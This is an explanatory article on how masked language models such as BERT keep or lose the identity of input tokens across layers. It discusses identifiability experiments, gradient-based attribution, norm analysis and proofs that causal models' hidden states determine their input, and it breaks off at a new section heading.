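# Token identity and context in masked language models: what attention, feed-forward blocks and vector norms show

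## How a masked language model builds context into word vectors

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides of them. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the best-known example. It starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word, and updates all the vectors together in each layer. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" also carries information about the words around it. Researchers dispute how much information about "bank" itself remains by then, and which parts of the network added the context.

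Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use BERT or similar models. GPT models are causal language models, which learn to predict the next word from only the words before it. Results on BERT do not necessarily hold for GPT models, because the two differ in both training task and architecture.

### Tokens and their vectors

The input to BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Most tokens are words or word pieces, each of which the model treats as one unit. "Flightless", for example, becomes "flight" and "##less". A few tokens are not text. [CLS] opens every input, and its final vector is used for tasks such as classifying a whole sentence. [SEP] separates one sentence from the next. [MASK] marks where the training procedure has hidden a word.

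Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller standard model. BERT adds to it a learned vector for the token's position and another for which of two sentences the token belongs to. It then normalises the sum before the first layer, as Mickus, Paperno and Constant note in *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022).

Jacob Devlin, in his slides on *BERT*, illustrates the need for context with the phrases "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". The embedding of "bank" is the same in both. The vectors that enter the first layer for "bank" differ slightly, but only because it is the third word of one phrase and the fourth of the other. The information that later separates the financial sense from the riverside one has to come from the other tokens. A hidden vector is the vector at one position after a given layer, and contextualisation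 is the change that information from other positions makes to it.

### One layer, step by step

BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters (learned numbers). All the layers have the same structure, which comes from the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network for translation. The equations below use slightly simplified notation from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). In them, $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

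Attention comes first. It runs in 12 parallel copies, or heads, and each head uses its own learned matrices to turn every position's vector into three shorter ones of 64 numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Head $h$ then computes a weight for each pair of positions:

$$\alpha^{h}_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q^{h}_i \cdot k^{h}_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one across all positions $j$. The output of attention at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values, which a further matrix $W_O^h$ expands back to 768 numbers:

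$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_j W^{h}_O + b_O$$

The phrase "on the river bank" has six tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP]. Each of the 12 heads therefore produces six weights for "bank", and the attention output for "bank" is the sum of 72 weighted vectors plus a constant. If a head gives "river" a large weight, it adds a transformed copy of the vector for "river" to the sum. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the same calculation as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, but the sum shows each token's contribution more clearly.

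Next, the residual connection adds the original vector back in:

$$u_i = \mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) + x_i$$

So the vector for "bank" goes forward whole even if no head puts any weight on its own position. Layer normalisation then rescales the result:

$$z_i = \frac{u_i - m(u_i)}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the 768 numbers, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension, and the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, normalisation gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7. Because $s(u_i)$ divides the whole sum, a large attention output can shrink the carried-over part of the vector. This shared divisor also later made it possible to split the output exactly by token. Attention, the residual connection and normalisation together make up the attention block.

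The feed-forward network follows. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed non-linear function $g$ to each of them, and narrows the result back to 768:

$$\mathrm{FF}(z_i) = g(z_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

One can also read this as a sum. Each of the 3,072 inner units has a fixed vector attached to it, and the network adds up those vectors, each in proportion to how active its unit is. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out this view, in which the network looks up stored content and adds it to the position. A second residual connection and a second normalisation, with learned values of their own, finish the layer:

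$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{FF}(z_i) + z_i\big)$$

These last three steps are the feed-forward block, and $y_i$ is the input to the next layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, because the index $j$, which runs over the other positions, appears only in the attention equations. Given the same $z_i$ at "bank", the feed-forward block returns the same output whatever the rest of the sentence contains. It can still change the proportions of what attention has mixed in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility.

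The feed-forward block also has most of the layer's capacity, measured by parameters. In one BERT-base layer, the two feed-forward matrices hold about 4.72 million parameters (two of 768 × 3,072), or two thirds of the layer. The attention matrices hold about 2.36 million (four of 768 × 768).

### Where the normalisation sits

BERT normalises after each addition, so a component $f$ turns $x$ into $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$. GPT-2, a causal language model from OpenAI, normalises each component's input instead, which gives $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe this change, along with one extra normalisation near the output, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Most later models also normalise the input to each component.

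The usual reason for moving the normalisation to the input is that it makes training more stable. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified network that BERT's arrangement produces large gradients near the output layer at the start of training. Such a model needs a warm-up, a period of very small updates. On a German-to-English translation task, leaving out the warm-up cut the score from around 34 BLEU (a standard measure of translation quality) to 8.45. Models with the normalisation moved to the input trained well without a warm-up.

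The size of the vector that the residual connections carry is what matters for word identity, and BERT resets it twice in every layer. Models that normalise each block's input instead do not reset it. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of the hidden vectors in such models comes to grow exponentially with depth as training proceeds. They also studied a third arrangement, $x + \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$, which the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 already used and which keeps the growth roughly linear. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3 to the list and leaves BERT's arrangement out of its analysis because modern Transformers have replaced it. The measured balance between the old vector and the new material in a BERT layer therefore reflects BERT's architecture as well as language, and would need to be measured again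 in a model with a different architecture.

### What filling in hidden words rewards

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random. The model had to name the original token at each of these positions, using the final hidden vector there. Of the chosen tokens, 80% became [MASK], 10% became a random token, and 10% stayed as they were. In their example, "my dog is hairy" turns into "my dog is [MASK]", or into "my dog is apple", or remains "my dog is hairy". (BERT also learned to judge whether one passage really followed another. This second task, which uses the [CLS] vector, matters less here.)

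Predicting masked words trains the model to use context. In "my dog is [MASK]" and "the sky is [MASK]", the vector for [MASK] is identical when it enters the first layer, because the token and its position are the same. Only attention can make the two vectors differ, and if they stayed the same, the model would have to make the same prediction for both sentences.

At the chosen positions that still show a word, the incentive is less obvious. The visible word is the original half the time and a random substitute the other half, and nothing in the input marks which. Suppose the context alone gives the visible word a probability $p$, and that substitutes come evenly from the 30,000 vocabulary entries. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the visible word is the original one is then about

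$$\frac{p}{p + 1/30{,}000}$$

If the context makes a word even mildly plausible, say $p = 1/100$, this probability is 99.7%, and the best policy is to copy the word. If $p$ is one in a million, it is about 3%, and the best policy is to ignore the word and guess from context. A vector therefore needs to keep its visible word to do well on plausible words, and to take in context to do well on substitutes.

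These visible positions make up only 3% of all tokens, against 12% for the masked ones, so training puts little direct pressure on the model to keep a word. But an unchosen token looks the same in the input as a chosen one that still shows its word, so whatever the model learns to do at the 3% it also does at the other 85%. Devlin and colleagues gave much the same reason for their design, which kept some words unchanged to bias the vectors towards the word actually present. They also tested the mix by training models with other proportions and using the frozen vectors to tag names in news text. The standard recipe scored 94.9 (F1, a combined measure of precision and recall), and masking every chosen token scored 94.0. That fits the argument, though the gap is small and tagging names only indirectly tests whether a vector keeps its word.

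In ordinary use, nearly every token BERT receives is unmasked and fits its context. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) infer that BERT then mostly behaves as an auto-encoder, a network that reproduces its input.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied how the training objective affects what each layer retains about token identity. They trained Transformers of the same design on the same data with different objectives, sorted the hidden vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about its input token. In the causal model, this information fell steadily with depth. In the masked model, it fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. They called the falling phase context encoding and the rising phase token reconstruction.

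The recovery in the top layers seems to reflect the model's prediction, which matches the input for an ordinary visible word, so it need not mean that the vector kept the input word throughout. When Voita and colleagues looked only at positions with a random substitute, information about the substitute kept falling while information about the original word rose. The dip in the middle layers may not show a real loss either, because clustering groups vectors by their largest differences, and the estimate could miss a word that survives in a small part of the vector.

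### Three questions in one

"How much of the word is left?" can mean at least three things, and the literature has a different kind of experiment for each.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) use "token identifiability" to describe whether someone who sees only the hidden vector could tell which token went in. A hidden vector is identifiable if some learned function maps it closer to the input vector of its own token than to that of any other token in the sentence.

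It can also mean how much of the vector comes from that token and how much from the rest of the sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measure this by splitting an attention block's output into one part per input token and comparing the norms (lengths) of those parts.

It can also mean which component made the change. Mickus and colleagues split BERT's output this way, with one term for the input and others for attention, the feed-forward networks and the constant offsets.

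An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Take vectors with just two numbers, and suppose that the context adds (0, 9) to whichever word is present:

- "bank": (1, 0) + (0, 9) = (1, 9)
- "shore": (−1, 0) + (0, 9) = (−1, 9)

Context makes up nine tenths of each resulting vector by length, but the sign of the vector's first number still identifies the word in every case. Brunner and colleagues report something similar in BERT, where most tokens stay identifiable although attention mixes in a great deal of context.

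A word's own contribution can also make up most of a vector without identifying the word. If a layer mapped both "bank" and "shore" to (9, 0) and the context added (0, 1), the word's own contribution would make up nine tenths of the result, but nobody could tell from (9, 1) which of the two words it had been.

Neither calculation shows which component is responsible for the change. For example, attention might have added only (0, 1), and the feed-forward network might have added (0, 8) in response. The feed-forward network would then account for eight ninths of the change's length, although all the information about the other words came in through attention.

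## Recovering the input word from BERT's hidden vectors

People who read attention maps usually treat attention to the fourth position as attention to the fourth word. After the first layer, though, the vector at that position already contains material from other words, so the reading is safe only if the vector still stands for its own word. Brunner and colleagues pointed to a long list of published analyses that took this for granted. Some added up attention to one position across layers, and others trained classifiers on hidden vectors to predict properties of single words. (The same paper proves that different attention weights can produce the same output, which is a separate problem for attention maps.)

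### The identifiability experiment

Let $x_i$ be the input vector at position $i$, which is the sum of the token, position and sentence embeddings, and let $e_i^l$ be the hidden vector at that position after layer $l$. Brunner and colleagues call $e_i^l$ identifiable if some function $c_l$ gives $c_l(e_i^l) = x_i$. They build this function from two parts:

$$c_l(e) = \mathrm{NN}\big(g_l(e)\big)$$

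Here $g_l$ is a continuous function that maps a hidden vector to another vector of 768 numbers, and $\mathrm{NN}$ returns the nearest input vector from the same text.

Searching through all continuous functions is impossible, so an approximation $\hat{g}_l$ was trained on pairs of hidden and input vectors. The token identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens in unseen texts for which the lookup returns the right input vector. A high rate proves that a working function exists, but the rate is only a lower bound because a better function might recover more tokens.

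The texts were the 408 development examples of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which consists of pairs of sentences that may or may not be paraphrases. BERT-base reads each pair as one input of 26 to 92 tokens, and the whole set has 21,723 tokens. For every layer, Brunner and colleagues compared three versions of $g_l$:

- no map at all, so that the lookup uses the raw hidden vector
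- a linear map, which is one 768 × 768 matrix
- a non-linear network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units

They used either Euclidean distance or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, to train each map and to look up its output. They split the data ten times, each time using 70% for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing. No text appeared in more than one part of a split, so the contexts in the test set were always new, although many of the words also appeared in training.

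With no map, most hidden vectors stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the recovery rate fell roughly linearly with depth. The linear map did much better. Using cosine distance, it still recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer, compared with about 1.7% for random guessing. The non-linear network did about as well as the linear map under cosine distance. A single matrix, the same for every word and context, can therefore extract nearly all the identity information these maps could find.

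Euclidean distance gave lower rates. At layer 11, the non-linear network trained that way recovered 82% of tokens. It recovered 74% with half the training data and 81% with nine tenths, so more data would probably not have closed the gap. The pattern across layers was similar on two other datasets, one of which averages only 11 tokens per sentence.

Brunner and colleagues also tried to match each hidden vector to the vectors of the layer just before it. Even the lookup with no map worked well. So each layer makes a small change, and the large distance between the input and the last layer builds up over twelve layers.

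### What a rate of 93% shows

The lookup chooses among the tokens of one text, about 58 on average, which is much easier than choosing among BERT's 30,000 vocabulary entries. Suppose a hidden vector narrowed its word down to a group of 30 vocabulary entries, a thousandth of the total, and the other 57 tokens in the text fell into this group only by chance. The right token would then be the only candidate about 94% of the time ($0.999^{57}$). Real words are not spread this evenly, but the calculation shows that the lookup could reach 93% even if the vectors did not distinguish "bank" from "shore", provided the text contained only one of them.

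Repeated words make the task harder. In one MRPC example, "pie" and "business" occur in both sentences of the pair. The input vectors for the two copies of each word differ only in their position and sentence embeddings, and the lookup has to return the right copy. In some of the errors, the map may therefore have recovered the right word at the wrong position.

A more serious worry is that the map may identify tokens by their position. No two tokens in a text share a position, so a map that recovered only the position part of $x_i$ could score well without any information about the word. Brunner and colleagues respond that tokens stay identifiable through the last layer, even though Lin and colleagues (2019) found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. A trained map might still use the positional information that remains.

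Their experiment on neighbouring tokens gives a better answer. They trained the same kinds of map to recover the input vector one, two or three positions to the left or right of the hidden vector. If only position mattered, this should have been about as easy as recovering the token at the same position, because a linear map can learn to turn the position vector for place 10 into the one for place 11. But the maps recovered neighbours far less often, and the rate fell with distance and with depth. Left and right neighbours also gave different results, although BERT is trained on both sides of the context. The experiment is a useful control in general because it uses the same candidates and equally powerful maps, and it shows that a hidden vector holds more about its own token than about the token next to it.

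Recovering the input word doesn't show how much of the vector it takes up, since a linear map can amplify a small component. Zhang and Bowman (2018), whom Voita and colleagues cite, found that untrained recurrent networks were better than trained ones for predicting the identity of the input word, presumably because they hadn't learned to discard it. For causal models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that exact recovery is almost always possible in principle.

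BERT's top layers might also predict a visible word from context instead of carrying it up from the input. Brunner and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish these possibilities, training linear maps to recover the input word from one layer and testing them on others. The accuracy of a map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% by layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 was 94% accurate on that layer and did better on almost every earlier one.

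This asymmetry suggests that at least part of the identity information is carried through the network. A map trained on layer 1 can rely on features that later layers overwrite, while a map trained on layer 12 can use only what remains at the end. If BERT had rebuilt the word in a new form in the top layers, the layer 12 map should have failed on layer 3, where that form would not yet exist. Residual connections make it plausible that the information is carried through, since a vector's old directions stay in place unless some component cancels them. A more direct test would replace a word with [MASK] and measure how often the same map still returned it, which would show how much the context supplies by itself.

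The last layer behaves differently from the rest. Maps trained on layer 11 suddenly got worse when applied to layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, which uses only the [CLS] vector and leaves the other final vectors free to change. To check, they looked at copies of BERT fine-tuned on tasks that also use only [CLS]. Matching vectors across the last layer became markedly harder with Euclidean distance, but much less so with cosine distance. This fits their explanation but does not rule out that the last layer also changes form to predict words.

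### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution to estimate how strongly a hidden vector depends on its own token. The method uses gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. In "on the river bank", for example, the gradient could relate the input vector for "river" to the hidden vector for "bank" at layer 6. Repeating the calculation for all six tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP], gives six sensitivities, and dividing each by their total gives its share.

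Formally, the gradient of $e_j^l$ with respect to $x_i$ is a table of 768 × 768 slopes, one for each pair of an input number and an output number. The share of input token $i$ in the hidden vector at position $j$ is the norm of this table divided by the sum of such norms over all input tokens:

$$c^{l}_{i,j} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e^{l}_j / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_{k} \left\lVert \partial e^{l}_j / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

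This method computes gradients from a hidden vector instead of the model's final decision, where gradient methods usually start, so it needs no particular task and can be applied at every layer. The share of token $j$ in its own vector at layer $l$ is $c^l_{j,j}$.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in its own vector | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
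| Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own vector | 0% | 18% | 30% |

The median share fell at every layer, and by the last one nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity was to other tokens. Still, a token's own share in the last layer was about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 tokens in an average text counted equally. Shares also depend on text length, and were slightly larger on the dataset with short sentences because the total was divided among fewer tokens.

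In the last layer, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to their own vector, but the linear map identified all but about 7%. So at least 23% of tokens were identifiable even though another token had more influence on their vector, as in the invented two-number examples. At every layer, more tokens were outweighed by another token than were unidentifiable.

Among the other tokens, immediate neighbours contributed more than distant ones at every depth, although the gap narrowed in later layers. Nothing in attention's design favours nearby positions, so BERT must have learned this from text. There were exceptions that make linguistic sense. In one example, "he" drew mainly on the verb "said", while "fit" drew first on its neighbours and, in later layers, on its object, "strategy", and on the other "fit" in the paired sentence. The [CLS] vector drew mostly on tokens around the border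 between the two sentences, a sensible source of information for judging whether one follows the other.

From about layer 4 on, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs also kept a larger share in their own vectors than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions did. A function word like "the" has little meaning of its own, and its role depends almost entirely on the surrounding words. An average over all tokens therefore hides how function words differ from content words, which are usually the ones people care about.

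### Why a gradient is not a contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, objected that a gradient ignores the size of the thing it multiplies. Take a simple sum:

$$b = k_1 a_1 + k_2 a_2, \qquad k_1 = 2,\; a_1 = 0.1,\; k_2 = 1,\; a_2 = 10$$

The gradients of $b$ are 2 and 1, so a gradient method gives $a_1$ two thirds of the credit. But $a_1$ contributes only 0.2 of the total 10.2, about 2%. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this to judging a token by its attention weight without considering the vector that the weight multiplies.

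They were criticising a follow-up study by Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), which applied gradients to the attention mechanism, and they admitted in a footnote that their example is linear while the real calculation is not. The objection still applies to Hidden Token Attribution, but how much it weakens the method depends on whether the gradient is taken with respect to the input vectors before or after BERT's first normalisation. After normalisation, the vectors have similar lengths, so a hundredfold difference like the one between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is unlikely.

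If the gradient is taken with respect to the raw sum of embeddings, which is how Brunner and colleagues define $x_i$, the problem takes another form. Doubling a raw input vector halves its gradient but changes nothing in the rest of the network, because normalisation removes the factor of two. A token with a long raw vector would then get a smaller share than one with a short vector, even though that length doesn't affect BERT's calculation.

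Gradients are also local, in that they describe the effect of a very small change in the vector for "bank", and no change that small turns "bank" into "shore". An attention head that gives nearly all its weight to one token may barely respond to such a change but respond strongly to a different word.

So 10.7% is a share of sensitivity, which does not mean that a final BERT vector consists of 10.7% its own word. The downward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages because the measure compares the same input vectors, with the same lengths, at every layer. Ignoring those lengths therefore cannot easily produce a steady fall from 30.6% to 10.7%. Later work also uses a version that multiplies the gradient by the input, and norm-based analysis avoids gradients by measuring the vectors that BERT adds.

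### How the training task changes what survives

BERT is only one model with one training recipe. Voita and colleagues compared training tasks using six-layer models with 512-dimensional vectors. The causal model steadily lost token information across its layers, while the masked model lost some and then recovered it. These findings held across different random starting points and training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs, so the differences very probably come from the task.

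Voita and colleagues checked their clustering estimate with a second test. They collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, then added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, so that "is" had to be distinguished from words like "are", "was" and "were". They counted how often the nearest neighbours of a hidden vector belonged to the same word. The curves were very similar to the clustering ones.

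This test is in one way stricter than the lookup on BERT, because a model could easily confuse the competing words. It also uses no trained map, so it works only if word identity is one of the main things that determine which vectors lie close together. The dip in the middle layers of the masked model is therefore compatible with the high recovery rates in BERT, since a word's identity can be easy to extract with the right matrix even when it no longer dominates the distances between vectors.

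The results look harder to reconcile in the top layers. In BERT, identifiability kept declining with depth, but in the masked model of Voita and colleagues, word identity became clearer again in the last two layers. This may be partly because the two tests measure different things. The lookup checks whether a hidden vector can be mapped back to the input vector, including its position, while the neighbour test checks only whether vectors for the same word lie near each other within one layer. To predict words, a masked model needs its final vectors to be grouped by word, but they don't have to resemble the input vectors. The masked model also lost positional information with depth, which would make the exact input vector harder to recover even as the word became clearer.

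A third model, trained to translate, lost information about its input words much more slowly than the causal one. This makes sense because a second network uses its vectors to identify exactly which word to translate. In the causal model, information about the previous token faded as information about the next one formed, whereas in the masked model the influence of the immediate neighbours grew until the second layer and then declined.

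When a masked model predicts the word at a visible position, the correct answer is usually the word already there, so keeping the input word also serves the prediction. A causal model has to predict the next token instead. Its vectors must also store information that later positions will read through attention, and both the prediction and this information have to fit in the same 512 or 768 numbers.

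Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, measured when this competition is resolved. Kim trained a 12-layer causal Transformer on 20 billion tokens of web text, then fitted a linear classifier at each layer to predict the previous token from the hidden vector. At layer 10 the classifier's average loss was 2.16 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct token. By layer 12 the loss had risen to 3.98 nats, or about 2%. A baseline that predicts the previous token from the current token alone had a loss of 5.24 nats, or about 0.5%. The final vector therefore still contained some information about the previous token, but most of what the classifier could recover at layer 10 was no longer recoverable.

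Kim then built models with two separate sets of layers, one to store context and one to predict. In a version with 12 layers of each kind, the storing layers kept information about the previous token through their last layer, where the loss was 2.03. In the predicting layers, the loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while next-token predictions improved. The information is therefore lost because a layer's vector has to become a prediction, not because of depth alone.

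These results concern the previous token, whereas Voita and colleagues tracked the token at the vector's own position, so the sudden drop in one study does not contradict the steady fall in the other. The results do show that examining only the last layer of a causal model can miss information that was easy to recover two layers earlier.

### Direction and length

Cosine distance recovered more tokens than Euclidean distance, so Brunner and colleagues conjectured that BERT encodes most of a word's identity in the direction of its vector rather than its length. BERT's architecture nearly guarantees this, because after layer normalisation only the learned rescaling can make vector lengths differ.

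The advantage of cosine distance may therefore come more from the maps than from BERT. A map trained with Euclidean distance has to reproduce the input vector's length as well as its direction. When a hidden vector could correspond to several words, the map's best output is roughly the average of their input vectors, which is shorter than the vectors themselves if they point in different directions. Euclidean lookup counts this difference in length as an error, while cosine lookup ignores it.

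Most later models do not reset the carried vector in this way, so the question can be tested in them by experiment. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the lengths of hidden vectors in seven causal models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Across 40 prompts, the standard deviation of the length within a layer was only 2% to 4% of the mean, and nearly all the variation between hidden vectors was in their direction.

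He also altered the largest component of the hidden vector at an early layer in ten models. When he scrambled its direction but kept its length, only 6% of the generated texts stayed the same, compared with 39% when he halved its length but kept its direction. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of direction, because scrambling is the larger change. Halving a vector moves it by half its length, while randomly scrambling its direction turns it nearly perpendicular and moves it by about 1.4 times its length.

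Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, removed this imbalance. To move a vector $h$ by a chosen distance $\delta$, they either multiplied it by $1 \pm \delta/\lVert h\rVert$, which changes only its length, or rotated it in a random direction by the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

which changes only its direction. They did this in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a causal model with 24 layers, whose hidden vectors there have lengths of about 15 to 25. At $\delta = 1$, rotation raised the model's prediction loss about 43 times as much as rescaling did. At $\delta = 5$ the ratio was 5.4.

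On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, changing a vector's length did more damage than changing its direction. Accuracy at choosing, for example, "the dogs run" over "the dogs runs" started at 89.5%. At $\delta = 5$, rotation lowered it by 1.6 points and rescaling by 20.4. Length also correlated weakly (0.14) with a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence, and rescaling removed most of that correlation.

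Vardhan and Teja also trained classifiers to name a word's part of speech. Accuracy was 82.3% with the full vector, 81.6% with direction alone, and 29.7% with length alone, compared with 16.7% by chance. Removing the length therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The low score for length is weaker evidence, because direction in this model takes 1,023 numbers and length is only one, and any single number would probably do badly. Part of speech is also a much coarser property than word identity, so these results support the conjecture about BERT only indirectly.

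The result for prediction loss does not hold in every model. In TinyLlama, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is RMSNorm, the model's normalisation method, which divides a vector by its overall size without first subtracting the mean. But RMSNorm cancels a change of length just as standard layer normalisation does, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that Guda tested also use RMSNorm, and scrambling the direction in those models did far more damage than halving the length. Repeating Guda's interventions with matched distances would show whether TinyLlama is the exception.

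## Proofs that hidden states determine the whole input

The 93% recovery rate for BERT's last layer is only a lower bound, so it leaves open whether any token is lost. For causal language models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues answer this question in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that such models are injective with probability one, meaning that no two different texts produce the same hidden vector at the last position of the final layer. In principle, this one vector therefore determines every token in the text.

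### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $s$ be a text of at most $K$ tokens, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $r(s;\theta)$ the final vector at the last position. Draw the initial parameters at random from any distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and take $T$ steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, every pair of texts satisfies

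$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

The trivial conditions are that the vocabulary and maximum length are finite, vectors have at least four numbers, and each layer has at least one attention head. The important assumption is that every component is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax is analytic, and so is GELU, the non-linear function in GPT-2 and BERT. Layer normalisation is also analytic if it includes the small constant that prevents division by zero. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not analytic because it has a sharp corner.

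The theorem rules out only that two different texts end up at exactly the same point. This is compatible with layer normalisation, which destroys information about arbitrary vectors by giving almost the same output for a vector and for its double. There are only finitely many texts, and they enter the model as isolated points in a continuous space, so layer normalisation can lose information about that space without merging any two of them.

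### Why collisions have probability zero

Take two texts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The texts collide wherever $h(\theta) = 0$. Because the model is built from analytic parts, $h$ is analytic, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, with a single parameter, $\theta^2 - 2$ is zero at two points, and the probability that a random real number is one of them is zero. The function $\max(0,\theta)$ is zero on half the line, but it has a corner, so it isn't analytic.

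We therefore need only find one setting of the parameters that separates the two texts. If they differ in their last token, as "the river bank" and "the river shore" do, we can set all the attention and feed-forward weights to zero. The residual connections then carry the last input vector through unchanged, and different embeddings for "bank" and "shore" keep the texts apart. With the same weights, different position vectors separate texts of different lengths. If the texts differ only earlier, as "river bank" and "savings bank" do, we can build one attention head that gives nearly all its weight to the differing position and copies information from there to the last position. These examples prove that $h$ is not zero everywhere, although no trained model would look like this. Since there are finitely many pairs of texts, their collision sets together still have no volume.

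Training could undo this only by squeezing a whole region of parameters into the collision set. One step of gradient descent on a loss $L$ moves the parameters by the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The determinant of this map's derivative measures how much the step expands or shrinks volume near $\theta$. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that at $\theta = 0$ it equals $(1-\eta^2\lVert w\rVert^2)^d$, where $d$ is the vector width and $w$ is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target. The length of $w$ is below 1, and the determinant is positive at $\theta = 0$. Because the determinant is also analytic, it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a region of parameters but cannot reduce its volume to zero. After any finite number of steps, the parameters still have probability zero of lying in the collision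 set.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to Adam, the optimiser that most language models use. The theorem describes an idealised training run, because it still assumes exact real numbers and excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice.

Exact arithmetic also matters after training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a causal model from Meta, the final vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A text of 4,000 tokens from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 68,000 bits. There are more such texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a final vector when the model runs at this precision. This limit doesn't apply to the vectors at all positions taken together, because each extra token adds another 4,096 numbers.

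### Searching for collisions

To look for collisions in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile. They compared the last-position vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion, in six kinds of causal model, including GPT-2 and Gemma 3. They found no collisions. The smallest distances in four of the models were far above their threshold of $10^{-6}$:

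| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Random texts are an easy test because most have little in common. For a harder test, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors and appended every vocabulary token to each. In Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Some of the closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

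The distances grow with depth, but the hidden vectors in these models also tend to get longer, so the growth alone does not mean that texts become easier to tell apart. Von Strauss ran similar tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that the smallest distances stayed roughly stable across layers once he corrected for vector length.

He also worked out how much disturbance a set of vectors can tolerate. If the closest two are a distance $m$ apart, moving every vector by less than $m/2$ cannot make any of them coincide. Rounding each of the $d$ numbers to a multiple of $\delta$ moves a vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so it is safe whenever

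$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with $m = 0.62$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the rounding step must be below about 0.01. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded hidden vectors to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, which allow only 16 values for each number. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, whereas rounding the hidden vectors directly erases small differences between texts.

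### Recovering a text one token at a time

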